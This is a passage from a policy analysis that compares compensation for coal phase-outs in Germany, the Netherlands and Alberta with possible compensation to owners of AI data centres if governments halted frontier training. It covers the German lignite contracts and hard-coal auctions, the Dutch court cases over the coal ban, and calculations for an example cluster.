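| Part that depends on lost profit | None | Up to €0.55 billion |
| Last closures | March 2030, apart from one unit on standby until 2033 | December 2038 |
| Approval | December 2023 | November 2025 |

Germany keeps up to €550 million of LEAG's compensation if carbon prices would have made the company's plants unprofitable anyway. RWE's compensation is the same whether its plants would have earned more or less than expected, so the public could pay too much or RWE could receive too little.

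The fixed €1.2 billion also depends on estimates. In 2020 Germany's consultants put the extra restoration and financing costs of closing the Lusatian mines early at only €14 million to €35 million. LEAG estimated its total damage, including the cost of supporting workers, at about €2 billion. Most of the fixed part must therefore reflect either support for workers or much higher later estimates of the mine costs.

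The estimate of LEAG's lost profit also depends on which business plan is used. Vattenfall, the previous owner, had expected to mine less. Under Vattenfall's plan, LEAG's forgone profit was €0.37 billion in present value, less than the €0.57 billion that Germany's payments were then worth. In 2017, the year before the Coal Commission started work, LEAG adopted a more ambitious plan that included mining in two areas where it had no permits yet. Germany replied that companies often revise such plans, which is true, but it also means that an owner who expects negotiations can increase its claim by planning to expand.

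### Where the 2030 exit stands

The 2022 agreement gave the government until 15 August 2026 to decide whether to keep RWE's three newest units in reserve until the end of 2033, but it missed the deadline. According to The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026), the economy ministry postponed a report on the 2030 exit, due by then, because it wanted to see the results of this year's auctions for new gas plants. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said the 2030 date had not changed and the government had not asked for an extension.

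Press reports disagreed about whether the reserve was settled. The trend.at article *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026) reported that the three units were to go into reserve for three years, while The Express Tribune treated this as only an option. Seyfferth's *Braunkohleausstieg 2030* (2026) reported in November that the government would not decide until 2027. So the closure date is still March 2030, but it is not yet clear whether the units will shut completely then.

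A reserve could cost extra because the €2.6 billion does not cover it, and Germany would need the Commission's approval again if the terms included State aid. RWE expects the first new gas plants to be ready in 2029 and 2030, which leaves little room for delay. The far-right AfD, which led national polls in August, wants to reverse the coal exit. The contract makes that harder, but a later government could presumably agree new terms with RWE.

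### Did Germany owe the companies anything?

RWE argued that the payment was not aid, because the German constitution protects property and Germany was only compensating for damage it had caused. In RWE's view, this protection covered the plants and mines, their open-ended permits, and the business as a whole. RWE had also invested for decades expecting to continue. LEAG added that it could have claimed under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects.

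ClientEarth replied that German law does not protect profits an owner only hopes to make, and that an owner who has already recovered its investment is owed nothing. Most of RWE's units had opened in the 1960s and 1970s. A study for the environment ministry found that a lignite plant typically pays back its cost in about 25 years.

The Commission largely agreed with ClientEarth on the law. Closure limits how RWE may use its property but does not expropriate it, because RWE keeps its land and buildings and can use them for something else. Owners normally have to accept such limits without payment unless the burden is exceptional, and even then the state should first consider giving them time to adapt.

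The Commission cited a 2009 German case about a farmer who kept laying hens and had expected to recover an investment over 15 to 20 years. Stricter animal welfare rules came in before then, and the court held that the farmer had no right to be protected from them until the investment had paid off.

Of RWE's 16 units, 14 would have no book value left when they closed. The other two, Neurath F and G, would have a combined book value of about €570 million in March 2030. They opened in 2012, two years after the government said it might eventually limit fossil fuel plants to a supporting role. The 2022 agreement gave RWE more than seven years' notice of their closure. The Commission concluded that German law probably required no payment, and that even if it did, a court would have awarded much less than €2.6 billion.

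RWE pointed to Germany's nuclear phase-out, after which four power companies received about €2.4 billion. The Commission distinguished the two cases because the state had broken a legal guarantee that the nuclear companies could produce specified amounts of electricity, while the lignite companies had no similar guarantee. Governments that guarantee data centres a period of operation to get them built quickly might later face claims for compensation.

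The finding that Germany owed RWE nothing meant that the payment was State aid. The Commission could still approve it as long as it did not exceed RWE's forgone profit, but RWE had no right to that amount. If a court would have awarded at most €570 million, Germany paid RWE around €2 billion extra for an agreed closure schedule and a promise not to sue. That is a high price, although a long court case could have delayed the closures.

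### Rewarding those who wait

Several critics told the Commission that compensation could keep polluting plants open, because an owner losing money on an old plant might wait for a payment instead of closing. Germany replied that the law set only the latest closing dates, and that an owner who closed earlier would still receive the full sum. This is a good rule because it removes the reason to wait once the amount is fixed. Before then, however, an owner who closes voluntarily still gives up any chance of payment.

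ClientEarth also pointed out that the revised calculation justified the whole payment with the profits of units that had closed or would close soon, so the money could not make RWE close anything sooner. The Commission answered that RWE had closed the units because it expected to be paid. Both can be right, because the promise of payment may have changed RWE's behaviour even though the money came too late to affect it.

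New investment is a bigger worry. A payment based on forgone profit is largest for the newest assets, so it favours companies that kept building after the risk of closure became clear. Suppose an investor is deciding whether to build a new cluster like the example cluster, for $10 billion. Over five years it would earn $3 billion a year from training, worth $12.14 billion today at 7.5%, or $2 billion a year from inference, worth $8.09 billion. The investor thinks there is a 60% chance that governments will halt frontier training just as the cluster is ready. Without compensation, the cluster is worth

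0.4 × 12.14 + 0.6 × 8.09 = $9.71 billion,

which is less than it costs, so the investor does not build. If the government will pay the full forgone profit, the cluster is worth $12.14 billion whatever happens. The investor would build it even if a halt were certain, and the public would pay $4.05 billion.

Governments could reduce this risk by announcing a date after which new investments earn no compensation. The Commission similarly treated 2010 as the point after which lignite investors had little protection. It relied on official energy policy and climate targets, which have no equivalent yet for AI. A statement by lab employees or an essay by a chief executive would probably not be enough to warn investors that their clusters might lose their purpose.

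### The same rule applied to the example cluster

Under the Commission's approach, a government could pay at most $2.60 billion, the forgone profit, for moving the example cluster to inference. The cluster has three years left, about as far ahead as German power companies sell their electricity, so the estimate would not depend on forecasts of profits decades away.

The claim still depends heavily on the assumed training income, because forgone profit is the difference between two much larger sums. If the cluster would have earned $2.5 billion a year instead of $3 billion, a sixth less, the forgone profit falls by half, to $1.30 billion. If the owner can persuade the government that it would have earned $4 billion, the claim doubles to $5.20 billion.

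Paying in instalments would also matter more for AI chips than for lignite plants. Ten equal yearly government payments totalling $2.60 billion, starting at once, would be worth $1.92 billion today. By the time the chips wore out three years later, the owner would have received four payments, or $1.04 billion. RWE is large enough to wait for its money, but a small cloud company with loans to repay might not survive that long.

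When RWE closes a plant, electricity becomes slightly more expensive and its remaining plants earn more. If the limit moved many clusters to inference, inference prices would fall and their owners would earn less. With the temporary 30% fall assumed earlier, the cluster's remaining income is worth $4.38 billion and its forgone profit rises to $3.42 billion. Governments would then have more compensation to consider, and owners who had never trained a model could ask why their own losses from lower prices did not count.

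A payment like LEAG's, which depends on showing lost profit, would resolve only part of this uncertainty. Anyone can observe the price of electricity after a lignite plant closes, because other plants still sell it. After a worldwide halt, nobody could legally sell frontier training, so there would be no market price for estimating what the cluster would have earned from it. The government could update the inference income each year but would still have to guess the training income.

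RWE's competitors complained that it would use the compensation to strengthen its position in renewable energy. The Commission answered that RWE would be no better off than if it had kept its plants running. If a joint AI project left some developers out and they were compensated, its members might make the same complaint about an excluded developer that used its payment to sell inference more cheaply. The Commission's answer would be less convincing in that case if nobody could check the developer's forgone profit.

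### Profits from models nobody has built

The $3 billion a year from training is hard to estimate because a developer earns nothing from training until it sells the finished model. A megawatt-hour sells for the same price whichever plant produces it, but a model's price depends on how good it is and what rivals have released by the time it goes on sale. Nobody knows either before the training run, and the developer may not know until well after it.

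A developer's share price is an imperfect guide to the value investors put on such models, because it also reflects existing models, interest rates and general enthusiasm, as the autumn fall in AI shares showed.

Developers' own profit forecasts would be worse, because developers compete for many of the same customers. If three developers each expected to win half of a market that will yield $10 billion in profit, they would together claim $15 billion, which is $5 billion more than the whole market would yield. Lignite plants have less of this problem, because each can sell its output at the market price without taking a particular customer from the others.

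The futures prices in RWE's calculation suggest a narrower rule, under which a government could count only the income that owners had already secured by contract when it announced the halt. Suppose the owner of the example cluster rents it to a developer under a take-or-pay contract for $3 billion a year. After a halt, the owner loses nothing as long as the developer pays. The developer still owes $3 billion a year but earns only $2 billion from inference, so it has lost $2.60 billion in present value. Because the contract shows who can claim, the owner and the developer can't both claim the same loss.

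The rule would exclude any profit the developer had hoped to earn above its rent, which may be most of what its shareholders paid for. The shareholders would object strongly, as RWE did. But a government cannot reliably estimate that profit, and the Commission's reading of German law suggests that German courts would not require compensation for it. Alberta largely avoided such forecasts by basing its payments to coal companies on book value.

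## Germany's auctions for closing hard-coal plants

A government that cannot estimate how much profit owners would lose by closing their coal plants can hold a reverse auction, in which owners bid the sum for which they would stop burning coal and the lowest bids win. Germany held seven such auctions for hard-coal and small lignite plants between 2020 and 2023. *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) describes it as the only country to have tried this. Germany negotiated over the large lignite plants instead, because two companies owned nearly all of them. With enough rivals, a bid should be fairly close to the owner's real loss, because an owner that asks for too much may lose the auction and one that asks for too little closes at a loss.

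### How a bid won

Owners sent sealed bids, in euros per megawatt, to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates Germany's electricity grid. Each winner received the amount it had bid, up to a ceiling. To rank the bids, the regulator divided each one by the plant's average yearly CO2 emissions per megawatt over the previous three years. It then accepted the bids with the lowest results until it had enough capacity.

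The regulator does not publish individual bids, so these two are invented. A modern plant runs 4,000 hours a year and emits 0.75 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, or 3,000 tonnes a year per megawatt of capacity. Its owner bids €60,000 per megawatt, which is €20 per tonne. An old plant runs 2,000 hours and emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, or 2,000 tonnes a year per megawatt. Its owner bids €45,000, which is €22.50 per tonne. The modern plant wins because its bid is lower per tonne, although it costs a third more per megawatt and emits less for the same electricity.

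The €20 is also a poor measure of what the state pays to avoid a tonne of CO2, because it is a one-off payment divided by a single year's emissions. The state pays €20 a tonne if the plant would otherwise have closed after a year, but only about €2 if it would have run for ten more years, and the auction ranks both plants the same.

Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, point out that when modern plants closed, older ones ran more hours to replace them, which cancelled part of the CO2 saving. Srivastav and Zaehringer would have ranked plants by emissions per unit of electricity instead. That would have favoured closing old plants, but closing one that hardly runs saves little CO2, however dirty it is.

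Southern Germany has a lot of industry and too few power lines from the north, so the regulator excluded southern plants from the first auction. It let them bid from the second auction on, but added a surcharge to the bids of plants the grid needed, which was about €118,900 per megawatt in the second auction. With the surcharge, the old plant above would have ranked at €82 a tonne. If it had still won, its owner would have received only €45,000 per megawatt, without the surcharge.

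### Why owners did not simply wait

An owner who expects a better price next year will not bid this year. Germany lowered the price ceiling from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last. From the fifth round on, if owners offered too little capacity, the regulator filled the gap by ordering the oldest plants to stop burning coal, with no payment to their owners. From 2027 there would be no payments for any closure. The law originally included an auction for 2027, but the European Commission removed it when it approved the scheme, according to Ember's *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020).

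Owners also could not be sure there would be another round. After the first two rounds, the regulator aimed to buy roughly the difference between the capacity it expected to remain and the legal limit, so it would buy less if plants left the market on their own. Scott and colleagues think the low bids in the second round came from owners who did not expect a third.

The table shows all seven rounds. The figures for the fifth and sixth come from *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023), slides that a consultancy prepared for the electricity supplier Green Planet Energy.

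| Round | Date | Sought (MW) | Won (MW) | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047–150,000 |
| 2 | January 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0–59,000 |
| 3 | April 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0–155,000 |
| 4 | October 2021 | 433 | 533 | 116,000 | 75,000–116,000 |
| 5 | March 2022 | 1,223 | 1,016 | 107,000 | 0–107,000 |
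| 6 | August 2022 | 699 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 7 | June 2023 | 542 | about 280 | 89,000 | 45,000–85,200 |

The regulator secured the closure of 10.7 of the 10.9 gigawatts it wanted, from 41 plants. Green Planet Energy puts the cost of the first five rounds at €627 million to €729 million, and the energy economists Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen reached a similar figure, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last two rounds added €59 million to €70 million at the winning prices. The total is well below the €1.2 billion that the consultancy Aurora Energy Research forecast in 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Planned coal exit auctions in Germany unlikely to achieve goals*.

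Per megawatt, the lignite contract cost about three and a half to four times as much as the auctions. This comparison makes the auctions look better than they were, because part of the lignite money pays for restoring mines. Lignite plants are also cheaper to run, while many of the hard-coal plants were losing money.

### Moorburg

Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, opened the 1.6-gigawatt Moorburg plant in Hamburg in 2015. Its two units were among the youngest in Germany's coal fleet when they won in the first auction in December 2020. A month later Vattenfall had to stop selling their coal power on the market, and it closed them for good in 2021.

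Ember reports that few people had expected Vattenfall to bid low enough to win. RWE announced that it would receive €216 million for its two winning plants, about €139,000 per megawatt, which left €101 million for the other nine winners. Even if Vattenfall had received all of that, Moorburg would have earned only about €63,000 per megawatt. German rules use a benchmark of €1.5 million per megawatt for investment in coal plants, so a new plant of Moorburg's size would be worth €2.4 billion, and the payment was at most about 4% of that. Scott and colleagues calculate that Vattenfall could have bid considerably more and still won.

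Vattenfall had several reasons to accept a low price. Ember estimates that even the newest hard-coal plants had been losing money since early 2019, and Hamburg had refused to buy Moorburg's heat. Scott and colleagues suggest that the Swedish government may also have pressed the company to leave coal. Moorburg was already largely stranded for economic reasons before Germany offered any money. Auction prices reflect what an owner can still earn from a plant, not what it cost to build, so an auction does little for the lenders of a plant that has already lost its value.

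### Paying for closures that would have happened anyway

Ember calculated that the seven largest winners of the first round had lost more than €200 million in the two years before it and had run at only 12% of capacity from January to October 2020. Of the hard-coal units it studied, 93% had been losing money since the end of 2018. Ember wanted a faster coal exit, and its estimate leaves out income from heat and from electricity sold in advance. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusually bad year. But the first round left only a month between the result and the end of normal sales, and Srivastav and Zaehringer note that this suited owners who had already planned to close.

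Compensation may even have kept some plants open. Scott and colleagues estimate that the fixed costs of running a coal plant are €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt a year. Suppose a plant loses €30,000 per megawatt a year and its owner hopes for the first round's average payment of about €66,000 per megawatt. Staying open another year to bid is worthwhile if the owner sees at least a 45% chance of winning. Scott and colleagues think only a few owners did this.

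Electricity then became far more expensive, so plants that looked unprofitable when their owners bid might have made money again. Germany probably paid owners for closures they already expected to make, though it is less clear that all of them would have closed their plants without the payment.

Events since the auctions ended are stronger evidence against paying owners to close plants. The regulator has not had to order any closures for 2027, 2028 or 2029, because enough owners left the market without payment. In September 2026 the remaining capacity was already about 2,100 megawatts below the limit for 2029, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Informationen zur Ermittlung des Anordnungsvolumens für die gesetzliche Reduzierung* (2026). Part of that margin comes from lignite closures under the contracts, but weak profits and the threat of being ordered to close without compensation seem to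 have been enough to close many hard-coal plants.

### Too few bids, and plants that came back

Four of the seven rounds attracted less capacity than the regulator sought. Every valid bid wins in such a round, so an owner who expects a shortfall can bid the maximum price. The average price in the third round was €102,799 per megawatt, 55% more than in the first, and the only winner in the sixth received the maximum. Frontier Economics' *How (Not) to Auction the Phase-Out of Coal* (2023) attributes the later shortfalls to the 2022 energy crisis. Plants had become much more profitable, but the law had fixed the maximum prices in 2020, so many owners preferred to keep their plants running.

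Orders to close without payment could remove far more capacity than needed. The last round fell short by about 262 megawatts, but the oldest plant on the regulator's list was a unit of nearly 780 megawatts owned by the utility EnBW, and the regulator ordered it to stop burning coal. A bid for that unit at the auction's price ceiling would have come to €69 million. Owners of plants that also supplied heat could instead claim a bonus for switching to another fuel. Claiming it barred them from the auctions, which may explain some of the missing bids. In all, the regulator ordered three plants with a combined 1.4 gigawatts to stop burning coal without payment, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

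Some winning plants did not close. If the grid operators considered a plant essential, the regulator could keep it in reserve, where it could not sell electricity on the market but had to be ready for emergencies. Heyden (875 megawatts), which won in the first round, and Mehrum (690 megawatts), which won in the second, went into reserve. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany let plants like these sell electricity again for a limited time. By January 2023, owners had announced the return of 12 units with 4,166 megawatts, about 40% of the capacity bought so far.

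Germany could reverse these closures because the plants were still standing. Clean Energy Wire (2026) reports that the war with Iran has since revived the debate about bringing plants back from reserve.

### An auction for frontier training

Owners who won Germany's auctions had to stop burning coal but could keep their plants and convert them to gas or biomass. A government could similarly pay owners of AI clusters to stop frontier training and let them use their chips for inference. The owner of the example cluster would accept any payment above $2.60 billion, the profit it would forgo, but would ask for more if it expected few rival bidders.

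A credible deadline would make this much cheaper. Suppose governments announce that frontier training will end without payment in one year. An owner that sells now gives up only one year of extra income, worth $0.93 billion, so any larger sum is acceptable. If the owner thinks there is only an even chance that the ban will arrive, its minimum is

0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 2.60 = $1.77 billion.

So doubts about the ban would cost the government up to $0.84 billion for this one cluster.

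The ceiling would also have to fall faster than Germany's, which dropped by 46% in just under three years. In a year, the example cluster will have two years left, and its forgone profit will have fallen by 31% to $1.80 billion. If the ceiling stayed level, the owner could train for another year and still ask for the same payment.

Competition is a harder problem, because a few developers do most frontier training and many of them share investors. Suppose governments want four of five large clusters to stop training. With five separate owners, each risks being left out if it bids too high. If one company owns two of the clusters, the other three are not enough to meet the target, so that company can ask the ceiling price for one of its own. Srivastav and Zaehringer conclude that auctions do not work where ownership is concentrated. RWE received 68% of the money in Germany's first round, even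 though there were plenty of bidders.

Developers also gain when rivals leave. German coal plants that stayed open earned slightly more as others closed, but the last company still training frontier models would have the market for the best models to itself. Developers who expect the most from their next model would refuse any plausible ceiling price, while those already thinking of giving up would sell. Every coal plant that closes reduces emissions, but buying out the weaker developers achieves much less if the strongest can still build a dangerous model. An auction looks better suited to smaller developers and cloud companies, which are more numerous and less able to absorb a loss, followed by a ban for the rest.

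Governments would need a measure to replace tonnes of CO2 when ranking bids. Chips are easy to count, but their number could be a badly misleading measure. Suppose the owner of a cluster of 100,000 chips asks for $2.6 billion, while the owners of ten clusters of 10,000 chips ask for $200 million each. The small clusters are cheaper per chip. But at the chip speed assumed earlier, the large cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, while each small one would need about 230. A government that ranked bids by price per chip would spend $2 billion and leave the most capable cluster running.

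A better measure might be the largest training run a cluster could finish in a fixed period, such as 90 days. That would still miss developers who link several sites into one run, and it would favor clusters that could train a frontier model but never would. Germany avoided the second problem by using past emissions, so a plant that had barely run ranked poorly. The equivalent for AI would be past training compute, but many clusters are too new to have three years of records. Owners who expected an auction could also train more to improve their rank.

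Finally, the buyer would have to check that the training had stopped and not just moved to other chips. Coal emissions can move in a similar way. The EU caps emissions by limiting the number of carbon permits, so when a German plant closes, other companies can buy the permits it no longer needs and emit more. Germany promised to cancel permits to prevent this. The world's training compute has no such cap, so a developer could be paid to stop training on one cluster and then rent another. The contract would have to cover all the compute the developer uses, including rented chips, and cloud companies would have to report large rentals.

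Inspectors can tell whether a power station burns coal, but they would also need to see inside a cluster, because the same chips can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. The cluster could be split into small groups with slow connections between them, since inference needs only a few chips at a time. This would hinder the largest pretraining runs most. It would be less effective against methods in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, because small groups of chips can do much of that work. Governments could hold back part of the payment until the chips wear out, but owners would then add the cost of waiting to their bids.

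## The Dutch coal ban and its transition period

Germany's auctions worked partly because owners who held out risked an order to close without payment. The Netherlands relied on such an order from the start. A 2019 law banned coal in power stations, gave most owners five or ten years to prepare, and promised no general compensation. The German energy companies RWE and Uniper sued for damages and lost, so the Dutch courts have had to explain when a government can give owners a transition period instead of compensation.

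### Five plants and three dates

Parliament's stated reason for the ban was that it was the most suitable way to cut CO2 emissions from coal plants (Staatsblad, *Wet verbod op kolen bij elektriciteitsproductie*, 2019). The draft sent to the Raad van State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, let every plant burn coal until the end of 2024. Plants that turn at least 44% of their fuel's heat into electricity could continue until 2030, which gave the three newest plants five extra years. The government then moved up the date for one old plant, Hemweg, to January 2020, according to a minister's answers to parliament on the document site 1848.

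| Plant | Owner | Opened | Coal forbidden from | Time after the law took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemweg | Vattenfall | 1994 | January 2020 | 12 days |
| Amer | RWE | 1993 | January 2025 | 5 years |
| Eemshaven | RWE | 2015 | January 2030 | 10 years |
| Maasvlakte (MPP3) | Uniper | 2016 | January 2030 | 10 years |
| Rotterdam | Onyx Power | 2015 | January 2030 | 10 years |

The law bans burning coal but does not require plants to close, so an owner can switch to biomass or another fuel. During the debate, the responsible minister called the transition periods "compensation in kind". Vattenfall got almost no transition period at Hemweg, and the state paid it €52.5 million, which the European Commission approved in 2020. A hardship clause also let the minister help any owner that the ban hurt much more than its competitors, but Uniper did not qualify.

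### The case for compensation

RWE claimed €1.4 billion in damages, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), which also reported that Uniper never disclosed its claim. *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*, by the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO, puts Uniper's claim at €1 billion. The three cases concerned the Amer, Eemshaven and MPP3 power plants, and Onyx was not a party to any of them.

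The companies argued that the government had invited them to build the plants. The state answered that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted compensation for bad investments. In a June 2022 plea (Transnational Dispute Management, 2022), the state's lawyers said the only question was whether, and how far, society must buy off polluters.

Both companies relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, as in German law, a state that only limits the use of property does not normally have to compensate the owner, but it must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's.

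On 30 November 2022 the Hague District Court rejected all the claims. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) explains that the court treated the ban as regulation because Uniper could still use its site and had already announced business plans without coal. The judges also expected an international company to follow developments that might lead to new rules, and to be especially alert if the public was debating whether its activity was acceptable. A minister quoted that passage in answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

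### What Uniper should have foreseen

On 24 June 2025 the Hague Court of Appeal upheld the earlier ruling in Uniper's case (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). The court assumed that MPP3 could not switch fuels at a profit and would have to close, but it still found no expropriation because Uniper held a lease of more than 79 years on a well-connected site in Rotterdam's port. The site may be quite valuable. In November 2026 Jumelet, a member of parliament, questioned the government about a report that Uniper was considering data centres on former power station sites, some of them Dutch (Jumelet, 2026, *Het bericht dat energiebedrijf Uniper onderzoekt hoe de locaties van voormalige energiecentrales*).

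The judges still considered a forced closure a very serious interference, since MPP3 had cost about €1.6 billion and would have burned coal for only about fifteen years. They also rejected the state's argument that coal would be unprofitable by 2030 anyway, because coal and future carbon permits had become much cheaper since the state made its calculations.

The case depended on what Uniper could have foreseen when it took its final investment decision in April 2009. An official energy report of July 2005 had warned that a coal plant built then would last until about 2050 and would have to stop emitting CO2 by about that time. In June 2007 the environment minister wrote that emissions from coal plants could not be reconciled with Dutch climate goals in the long run. The minister wanted to make CO2 capture compulsory within ten years and wrote that anyone building a plant should budget for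 it. Uniper's predecessor told the city of Rotterdam in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture to be feasible at its new plant, MPP3, by 2020. The plant has never captured any CO2. The court held that a company that knew all this in 2009 should have expected some other drastic measure if capture failed, although no minister had mentioned a ban.

Uniper argued that only a law already in force could count as a warning. The court disagreed, citing a European case about an Irish mussel company that had bought a new boat in 2008 while the European Commission was pursuing Ireland over environmental rules. The company could not then claim that a temporary closure of its harbour was unforeseeable.

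Uniper had some evidence on its side. In 2003 the economy minister wrote that an investor in a coal plant must be certain that it could still run in fifteen years, and in 2004 he wrote that a new plant would be welcome. The court replied that this encouragement had always come with conditions. If Uniper had bet that the government would eventually put cheap, secure electricity ahead of the climate, it had to bear the loss. This seems a little harsh on Uniper, since the warnings are easier to pick out of six years of mixed signals in hindsight.

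The judges gave the ten-year transition "some weight", because 2030 was the latest date that still met Dutch climate obligations and Uniper could use its plant freely until then. They gave much more weight to the warnings before 2009.

Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) rejected RWE's claim for Amer on the same day. RWE had initially estimated its loss there at €62 million. The court judged the interference moderate at most, because Amer's technical life ends in 2033 and RWE had already converted it to biomass with €2.3 billion of state support. The court heard RWE's appeal over Eemshaven at the same sitting. Eemshaven is of the same generation as MPP3, so much of the reasoning about MPP3 seems to apply to it. It is unclear whether either company has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

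Both companies also brought arbitration cases under the Energy Charter Treaty. Uniper withdrew its case in December 2022 because of the German government's rescue package, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer. According to IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*, the Netherlands persuaded the German courts that an EU company could not bring such a case against an EU state. RWE then dropped its claim, and the tribunal closed the case in January 2024.

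### A cap that the state did pay for

On the day the ban took effect, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the environmental group Urgenda had won, requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. That ruling was the reason for a second, temporary restriction on coal plants, according to Internetconsultatie's *Wijziging van de wet verbod op kolen bij elektriciteitsproductie*. Parliament passed the restriction in July 2021. From January 2022, a plant could emit at most 35% of the CO2 it would emit at full output, according to *Kolenstop voor het klimaat*, a paper by the campaign group Natuur & Milieu.

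This time the state compensated the owners, who had planned for unrestricted use until 2025 or 2030 and had less than six months' notice of the cap. The amount was hard to settle because energy prices were so volatile. CE Delft's *Beleid kolencentrales tot 2030* (2022) warned that the state could pay far too much or too little, and recommended adjusting any future compensation afterwards to actual market conditions. The government soon dropped the cap because the war in Ukraine threatened gas supplies, and a law later formally withdrew it (Staatsblad, 2024).

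Schut (2026), in *Deze gemeenten hebben een potje voor wie met kolen werkt*, reports that Breda, Groningen and Rotterdam each received €500,000 this year to retrain coal workers and make up part of their lost income.

### Notice in place of money

The Dutch payments suggest that advance notice can replace compensation if it is long compared with the asset's remaining life. The newest coal plants only partly met that condition. If a plant would earn the same profit in each of the next thirty years, the first ten account for 58% of its present value at a discount rate of 7.5%, so an owner given ten years' notice still loses about two-fifths of the value.

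Chips wear out much sooner. The example cluster has three years left and earns $1 billion a year more from frontier training than from inference. With one year's notice of a halt, the owner keeps the extra billion for the first year and loses it for the next two:

1/1.075² + 1/1.075³ = 0.87 + 0.80 = $1.67 billion.

The table gives the forgone profit for other notice periods, in billions of dollars, and compares a move to inference with a complete shutdown.

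| Notice | Cluster moves to inference | Cluster shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 7.80 |
| One year | 1.67 | 5.01 |
| Two years | 0.80 | 2.41 |
| Three years | 0 | 0 |

Even a one-year transition would let the owner recover what it spent and lose only the profit it had hoped for. A cluster that trains for a year and then runs inference for two is worth $6.13 billion, slightly more than its book value. If the cluster had to shut down, two years' notice would let it earn $5.39 billion, enough to cover the $5 billion debt.

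However, the example cluster is two years old, so its owner would lose less than the owner of a newer one. A cluster that opened on the day of the announcement would have five years left, and with three years' notice its owner would still lose $1.45 billion. Spending on AI has grown so fast that many chips are nearly new. Five years' notice would cover all of them, provided that nothing bought after the announcement was protected. Buildings and leases last longer, but a data centre can be used for inference as easily as for training.

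A transition period would let training continue in the meantime, and developers would have a strong incentive to rush. The Dutch government could accept ten more years of coal because it could add up the CO2 and check the total against its 2030 target, but nobody can calculate the harm from a single dangerous model that way.

A government can also combine advance notice with compensation. Announcing a halt one year ahead instead of two would cost the example cluster's owner another $0.87 billion. If the government thinks avoiding a year of frontier training is worth more than that, it can pay the owner the difference and halt training a year earlier.

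For a phase-out date to work, owners must also believe it will hold. Dutch coal plants had produced more electricity by August 2026 than in all of 2024, according to a *Financieele Dagblad* headline quoted in GeenStijl's *Groene Groei! Nederlandse kolencentrales gaan HARD*. In September, Drimble's *Duur gas en dreigend stroomtekort* (2026) described a cautious new debate about keeping the plants open after 2030. AI developers that expected a similar debate about their own deadline would keep buying chips for training.

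### Have AI investors been warned?

Under the Dutch approach, a court would ask what the owner of a cluster could have known when it bought the chips. There have been prominent warnings since 2023, but few came from governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The proposals for training ceilings and this year's calls to slow down came later.

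A court would probably give these warnings some weight. The district court expected companies to be most alert when the public is debating whether an activity is acceptable, as it now is with frontier training. The appeal court also used Uniper's own letters against it. A developer whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, or had asked Congress to let the government block training runs, could hardly claim that a limit was a complete surprise. The argument is weaker against a landlord or lender who signed nothing.

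Governments have said much less. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they proposed no limit on training. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so European investors can expect more rules, though not necessarily a ban. The Trump administration has encouraged data centre construction and revoked an earlier order that required developers to report their largest training runs. The Dutch state also encouraged coal plants, but it told investors that emissions would have to fall drastically within the plants' lifetime, and no government has attached a comparable condition to AI data centres.

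So an owner who bought chips in 2026 could fairly argue that it could not have foreseen a halt to frontier training. It might still lose, because it would still have a valuable inference business and a court would probably treat the halt as regulation. A shutdown would be different, because Uniper kept a site with a 79-year lease, while the example cluster's owner rents its building and would be left with chips it could not use. American courts would apply their own law. For most regulations, they follow the *Penn Central* case of 1978 and weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action, which overlap with much of what the Dutch court considered.

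A government that wanted to avoid such claims could officially warn investors, before deciding on any limit, that frontier training may face a ceiling within a few years and that they should plan for one. The Dutch energy report gave a similar warning for coal in 2005. Most chips bought before the warning would be obsolete within five years, while coal plants can run for decades after such a warning. The warning would raise AI companies' borrowing costs as soon as it appeared, and some weak borrowers might fail even if no ceiling ever came.

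## Alberta's payments and the conversion of coal plants to gas

The Canadian province of Alberta gave its coal companies fifteen years' notice and also paid them. In November 2015 a newly elected government promised to end coal power by 2030. A year later it signed contracts with TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO, which owned the coal units with the longest remaining lives. It agreed to pay them about C$1.36 billion in equal yearly sums until 2030. The contracts forbid burning coal after that year but let the owners keep their plants and run them on another fuel. The owners chose natural gas, which makes Alberta the coal phase-out most similar to moving AI clusters from training to inference.

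### A price based on book value

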